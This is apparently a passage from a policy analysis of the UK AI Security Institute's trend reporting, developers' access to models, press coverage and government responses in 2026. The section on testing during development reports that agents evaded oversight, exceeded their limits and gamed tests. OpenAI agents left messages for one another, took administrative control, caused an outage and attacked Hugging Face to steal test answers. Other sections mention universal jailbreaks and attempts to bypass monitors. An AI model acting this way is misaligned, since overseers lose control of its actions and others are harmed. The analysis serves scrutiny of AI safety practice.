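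A developer could therefore withhold a model entirely, supply only the version with safeguards, refuse fine-tuning, or leave too little time for slow tests, and AISI could do little about it. Companies do have reasons to cooperate. Beaumont credits the rigour of AISI's tests, and joint work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses that the companies would have wanted to find before criminals did. But developers have less reason to help AISI measure their models' most dangerous capabilities than to help it test safeguards.

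In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and had not given it to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, the second model in a month that it had not submitted to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). In April 2024 the British and American testing institutes had agreed to share access to models, according to AISI.

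The Trump administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of a Telegraph report, published in The Straits Times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so AISI must have waited longer than that for Mythos 5.1. The reversal left the companies free to refuse access. The interruption overlapped with AISI's own pause in its riskiest cyber tests.

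In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. It also noted that most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would find it much harder to force an American company to share an unreleased model, especially if the US government had asked the company not to.

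Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and do more to set standards for private testing firms and research ways to verify claims about AI. This would give the institute useful work during a dispute, but would not produce the measurements a trend report needs.

### Unnamed models and secret tasks

AISI says it leaves names out of the Trends Report because it wants to show broad trends, not compare developers. It withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. In February 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) gave the risk of manipulation as another reason not to publish detailed results and methods. A developer that knew the questions could train a model on them, and the model's score would then be a poor measure of its wider ability.

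The case for secrecy is strong for weapons-related tasks. A marking scheme for a laboratory plan lists the components the plan cannot work without, which would help someone trying to carry it out. Withholding company names is harder to defend on these grounds, because a name does not help anyone make a weapon. A better argument is that a company may be more willing to lend an unreleased model if it does not expect a public ranking. The Trends Report does not make this argument, but it follows from AISI having to ask companies for access.

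The report's safeguard findings show what readers lose. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two models released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes and a publicly known method for one model, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and a new method for the other. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and some recent systems were vulnerable to basic, widely available ones.

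AISI attributes most of this variation to how much effort companies put into their defences. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A hospital or bank choosing a model would therefore need to know which companies had built good defences, but the Trends Report does not identify them. Companies with weak defences also avoid public pressure to improve them. Outsiders cannot compare AISI's score for a model with their own test results because they do not know which point on the chart represents that model.

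AISI's later work weakens the argument that developers might stop cooperating if it named their models. In July 2026 it published cheating rates for five named models, and OpenAI's three had the highest. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards switched off. This does not prove that every developer would accept being named, but it does show that naming models need not end AISI's access.

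*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a compromise used in other industries, in which independent auditors examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. AISI already sees confidential material, and it could name developers in a trend report after giving them time to fix what it finds. Something similar happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks "within hours", and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. The newsletter also reports that Illinois has passed the first state law requiring AI developers to undergo annual independent audits.

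### What companies publish and what they leave out

Bengio's group can review only what someone has measured and published, though it does not need developers to give it access to their models. The 2026 edition's chart on biological and chemical weapons, for example, relies on developers' own documents. A company that publishes nothing does not appear on such charts, so the companies that disclose the most can look the most dangerous. Companies also comment on drafts of the report, but they cannot decide its text.

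Missing documents are still a problem. When SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, a group called the Midas Project said the company had not published the transparency report that California law requires and argued that it may have broken the law. Reviewers can use outside tests once such a model is public, but those tests will not show what the company found before release or which precautions it considered.

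Some measurements are almost impossible for outsiders to check. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the company's own index of how well models help build their successors. This is one of the capabilities governments most want to track, but a review panel can do little more than repeat the company's number.

To study whether larger models are more persuasive, AISI's researchers needed to know how much computing power had gone into training each one. Where companies kept that secret, the researchers used Epoch AI's estimates. Random errors in those estimates would make any link between size and persuasion harder to measure.

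### American and European routes

In June 2026 the American government began to restrict releases while it assessed what models could do. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government barred non-Americans from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic could not tell who was a citizen, so it suspended access for everyone. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for weaknesses in software. It lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with officials on a system to detect such jailbreak attempts.

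OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The delay gave officials 13 days to assess GPT-5.6, but the developers had no settled rules to plan around. Both asked for a consistent process, and OpenAI said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default.

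The White House completed a framework in early August. Companies can submit a frontier model for up to 30 days of government review of its cyber capabilities before release, according to the Center for AI Safety. Officials briefed the major developers at a closed meeting on 4 August and did not plan to publish the details. Senate Democrats called for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the White House's framework.

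Officials describe the framework as voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse after what happened to Fable 5. The government could therefore, without any new law, get more reliable access than AISI has. The public would gain little, however, because the government can learn a great deal about a model in a 30-day review without adding anything to a published trend. The time limit also favours automatic tests. The independent laboratory trial with novices gave its participants eight weeks, so a similar trial would not fit into the review.

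Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models without relying on developers' goodwill. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market or fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Refusing access is therefore expensive for a company that wants European customers. But a regulator gathers evidence to decide whether a company has broken the law, and it may keep much of that evidence confidential. Companies may also speak less openly to an official who can fine them than to AISI's researchers, who cannot. Legal powers would protect a monitoring series against sudden loss of access, but the series would still need a duty to publish and some of the informal cooperation AISI has now.

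### Testing during development

Access just before release can come too late, even when it is guaranteed. OpenAI researchers disclosed in August that, since May 2026, agents in the company's separate cyber test environments had been leaving messages for one another. Some gained administrative control of internal systems and caused an outage on 4 July. The company removed the agents' message board and continued training. The agents built another within days, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. This happened during training and internal testing, which a review of a finished model would not have covered.

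In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI writes that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to oversee their systems. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes AISI's proposals as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

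Some developers already let AISI look at work in progress. In November 2025, AISI reported on tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 it reported on attempts to bypass the monitors that AI companies use internally. These examples show that earlier and deeper testing is practical when a developer agrees to it.

Regular tests during development would also make trend charts more accurate. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal uses of its Astra model that did not meet new security standards. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a chart based on release dates shows the model's abilities at least 27 days after the company began using it. Tests at several points in training could show when an ability first appeared, but companies have good commercial reasons to resist prompt publication of the results, which would reveal details of unreleased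 products. The parliamentary committee wants the government to strengthen controls on training and internal use. Under AISI's voluntary approach, each developer would still decide whether to allow outside tests during those stages.

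## How the reports were received and used

In the press release for AISI's first Trends Report, the UK government promised "hard numbers" in place of speculation. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, called the report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the speed of AI progress. Further down in the release, the government warned that the findings are neither a prediction nor an assessment of the risks AI poses in the real world today.

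AISI gives similar warnings in the report, telling readers not to treat the results as a forecast or use them to compare models. It does not strictly follow its own rule about forecasts, since it says in the introduction that it is plausible the trend could lead, "in the coming years", to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

### What the press releases changed

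The British release makes safeguards look better than AISI's evidence does. It reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours "between model generations", and calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The figure compares only two models, so it is weak evidence about models in general. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* followed the government's emphasis in its headline, but also reported that every system AISI tested remained vulnerable.

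Some of the changes made progress sound smaller. Officials wrote that an expert-level cyber task required "up to 10 years of experience", whereas AISI had written that it required over ten. They also described the doubling time more carefully than AISI's own summary did, applying it to the duration of "some cyber tasks" rather than to "performance in some areas".

The announcement of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* left out a more important detail, the success rate. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) carried a statement from the report's Office of the Chair that AI could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". This was probably the report's figure for a 50% success rate; AI could reliably do only half-hour tasks. A minister who read only the announcement would not have known that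 AI failed at the longer tasks about half the time.

### How 4.7 months became four

AISI's 4.7-month doubling time applied only to the length of narrow cyber tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate under a token limit. AISI wrote in its May 2026 post that the fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

Business leaders had received a simpler version a month earlier in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter dated 15 April from Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then security minister. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AISI had found "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. They did not mention the success rate, the token limit or that the measurement was of task length.

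The ministers also gave a faster rate than AISI later published. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 5.9-fold in a year and 34-fold in two, but if it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold and 64-fold. The ministers may have rounded the February estimate down or used a newer internal one, but they did not explain which in the letter.

The trade association techUK repeated the sentence the next day in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), attributing it to "AISI's latest report", which made it sound like a published finding. Quinn's *UK Ministers Sound Alarm Over “Superhacker” AIs* restored one condition by specifying that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling.

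Reporters who worked from AISI's own post in May did better. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quoted the estimate with its success rate, token limit and starting date, along with AISI's warning that the evidence does not show how models would perform "against defended enterprise systems". But it attributed a 4.2-month doubling time in "software-engineering capability" to METR, when AISI had calculated that figure from METR's data on task length.

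ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explained the 80% threshold and the token limit, but its opening described a repeated doubling as a single one that took "just 4.7 months". The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* opened by claiming that AISI had revised its estimates upwards twice, although AISI had revised them only once.

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Conditions given |
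|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Length of narrow cyber tasks | 4.7 months | Success rate, token limit, period |
| Kendall and Jarvis | "Frontier model capabilities" | 4 months | None |
| techUK | "Frontier model capabilities" | 4 months | None |
| Quinn | AI cyber capabilities | 4 months | Subject area |
| Help Net Security | Cyber time horizon | 4.7 months | Success rate, token limit, period |
| ITPro | Length of cyber tasks | 4.7 months | Success rate, token limit, period |

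So ministers left out the conditions before any journalist did. This did little harm to the letter's purpose, because companies should install security updates whether the doubling time is four months or eight. But Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that "the trajectory is clear" and told companies to plan for a rapid increase over the next year. They were using the curve as a forecast, which AISI had advised against.

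Campaigners simplified the earlier figure too. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that wants to pause frontier AI development, submitted evidence to Parliament in January 2026. Its summary said that "relevant capabilities" were doubling roughly every eight months. The main text correctly refers to the duration of cyber tasks but omits AISI's 50% success rate and its description of eight months as an upper bound. PauseAI UK also described the rise in self-replication scores as a rise in the ability "to propagate and persist without human authorisation", but AISI's tests were simplified, and models struggled with persistence in particular.

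### Praise, complaints and answers

Much of the early response summarised the reports. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) went through the findings chapter by chapter, with page numbers, and criticised none of them. When the second *International AI Safety Report* came out, Scott Singer and Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, introduced it as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date, which is a reason to take the report seriously but not an assessment of its findings.

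Sceptics think the subject attracts too much alarm. Yann LeCun, who with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton is often called one of the "godfathers" of modern AI, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival as "complete B.S." He was criticising the underlying worry, not a particular chart. Bengio answered in February 2026 that a government can prepare for all the plausible scenarios without knowing which one will come true. He also thought the debate had matured since late 2023, when it rested mostly on opinion and theory.

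That answer works for precautions that impose little burden or are useful in any case, but less well for burdensome ones, where the likelihood of each scenario matters a great deal. Bengio has since used stronger language. When the UN's scientific panel published its report in July, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua. A sceptic could fairly reply that scientists cannot guarantee the safety of many technologies, so the statement doesn't indicate how likely such harm is. On capabilities, though, the charge of exaggeration has become less convincing, since models overtook several of the 2026 edition's findings within months.

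PauseAI UK complained that AISI does not get to see enough information. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, created no way for reports of AI failures to reach AISI. The group also argued that voluntary sharing was not enough, pointing out that Google DeepMind had not shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI before its release. The more familiar complaint, that the Trends Report does not name models, is weaker now that AISI has begun naming them in single-topic reports.

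The argument about scope depends on which harms a critic cares about. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* had criticised the first *International AI Safety Report* as too narrow, and the second edition was narrower still. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the British government was also struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. More measurements would not settle that, because ministers with a chart of cyber skills would still have to decide whether to put cyber attacks ahead of, say, fake intimate images.

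Bengio's group had conceded when introducing the Key Updates that a yearly report was too slow. MPs complained about the delay in arranging a meeting with AISI. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to ask for an urgent meeting. It had first requested one in July, and AISI had not confirmed it until that week. AISI had some excuse, as it was dealing with the aftermath of its July security incident. But it publishes few of its results in full, which gives it more reason to answer Parliament's questions promptly.

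By October, people were asking whether measurement was enough. Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose, and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. AISI depends on companies' cooperation, so it cannot easily campaign for laws to control them.

### The American absence

The United States supported the first *International AI Safety Report*, which named the US Department of Commerce. The second edition lists nominees from China, India and the UK but none from the United States. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the American government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final version.

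The reason is still unclear. American officials may have objected to something in the text, or the administration may have been withdrawing from international commitments generally. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

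The US government's refusal to endorse the findings had little effect on the science, since American academics and companies still commented on drafts, and METR and Epoch AI supplied many of the measurements. It mattered more politically, because American officials who want to ignore the findings can now point out that their government never endorsed them. Bengio said that wider consensus would be better.

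The Straits Times described the Trump administration's October reversal on AISI's access to American models as a softer stance on international AI safety work. The reversal is not evidence that the administration supported Bengio's report, since an administration can let companies share models with an ally without joining an international review.

### Advice to companies and tests inside government

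The April letter is the clearest case of ministers acting on AISI's measurements. Kendall and Jarvis said they wrote it because AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos model substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, and because capabilities were doubling faster than expected.

AISI's results affected when the ministers wrote and how urgent they sounded, but not what they advised. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, obtain the government's Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for free warnings from the NCSC. They described these as the same measures they recommended against traditional threats.

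According to techUK, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar appeal in the *Financial Times* at about the same time. That shows coordination within government, but not how much AISI's figures contributed to the NCSC's judgement. AISI's role is clearer in its joint article, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces advice on using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. AISI worked on this advice with the NCSC after reporting rapid progress on simulated network attacks.

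Officials also tested frontier models on the government's own systems. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cites AISI's evaluations as evidence that models were improving quickly at cyber tasks, but warns that a high benchmark score may not carry over to real use. Officials sensibly took the scores as a reason to run a more realistic test rather than assuming that the models would work.

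Two pilots later helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses, and in October the government decided to extend the programme, citing the pilots' results as its reason. AISI's evaluations may have helped to start the work, but they did not produce those results.

### From written answers to a bill

Regulation changed more slowly. In a written answer to Parliament on 23 February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would act "where evidence shows further measures are needed". He also said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

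Two months later, an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. In the answer, dated 28 April, Narayan (2026) repeated the government's position on regulating AI at the point of use and said AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions. Less than two weeks earlier, ministers had told businesses that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. In April, then, the government used this evidence to justify a public warning but did not change its stated position on regulation.

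The government's position had shifted by the autumn. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September that the government would not support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was exploring narrower national security measures. On 12 October ministers announced some of these in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). They would prepare for major incidents involving AI agents, look at how operators could report near misses, and consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The risks they named included AI systems escaping human oversight.

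PauseAI UK had asked for something similar in January, citing the Trends Report and Bengio's First Key Update. It wanted operators to report new kinds of AI failure even when someone had prevented the damage, and essential services to be able to shut down a compromised AI system. The similarity is not evidence that its submission, or the reports it cited, persuaded anyone. Between January and October, agents had attacked outside targets during tests at both OpenAI and AISI. Those attacks are at least as likely to have prompted new rules on incidents as the Trends Report from the previous December.

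Another of PauseAI UK's proposals would have given AISI's findings legal force. The bill required ministers to report to Parliament at least every five years. PauseAI UK wanted a report at least every two years, and an additional one within twelve months if AISI published an assessment that AI capabilities had passed criteria set in advance. If task length doubled every eight months, it would grow about 180-fold in five years and eightfold in two. PauseAI UK argued, sensibly, that shorter intervals would be appropriate even if progress slowed. The legal trigger would visibly link AISI's findings to a government duty, which the present arrangement does not do.

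On the day of the October announcement, Narayan told Parliament that AISI's work had "demonstrated why independent scrutiny matters" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He argued that ministers could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks. He used AISI's record to argue for keeping an expert testing body, rather than citing a particular result to support a particular rule.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given the same day, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison fits AISI poorly because the institute has experts but no law to enforce.

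### Delhi and the G20

Bengio's report has had a more diffuse influence. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about AISI, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited the first edition's warning that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The citation shows that the report had reached a senior minister, but not that it changed what he did, especially as his own department had commissioned it.

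The second edition appeared about two weeks before the India AI Impact Summit. According to its press release, the findings "will inform discussions" there, but that plan is not evidence that they changed anything governments agreed in Delhi.

China Daily quoted Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, who suggested only that policymakers should prioritize understanding a "potentially quite wild situation". Others drew firmer conclusions. techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* said the report showed an urgent need for the international community to develop frameworks that separate legitimate biology research from malicious work. The report makes no policy proposals, though techUK's account could give the impression that it does.

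In Britain, AISI's evidence had reached the prime minister, Andy Burnham, by 30 November, when he called for a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his call alongside AISI's view that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. AISI published its letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to Burnham on the same day. The timing suggests that ministers and AISI planned the announcements together, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence shaped Burnham's policy or helped him present one he had already chosen. A cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before had also given Burnham a more immediate reason for concern. He told a parliamentary committee on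 30 November that AI had apparently assisted the attack.
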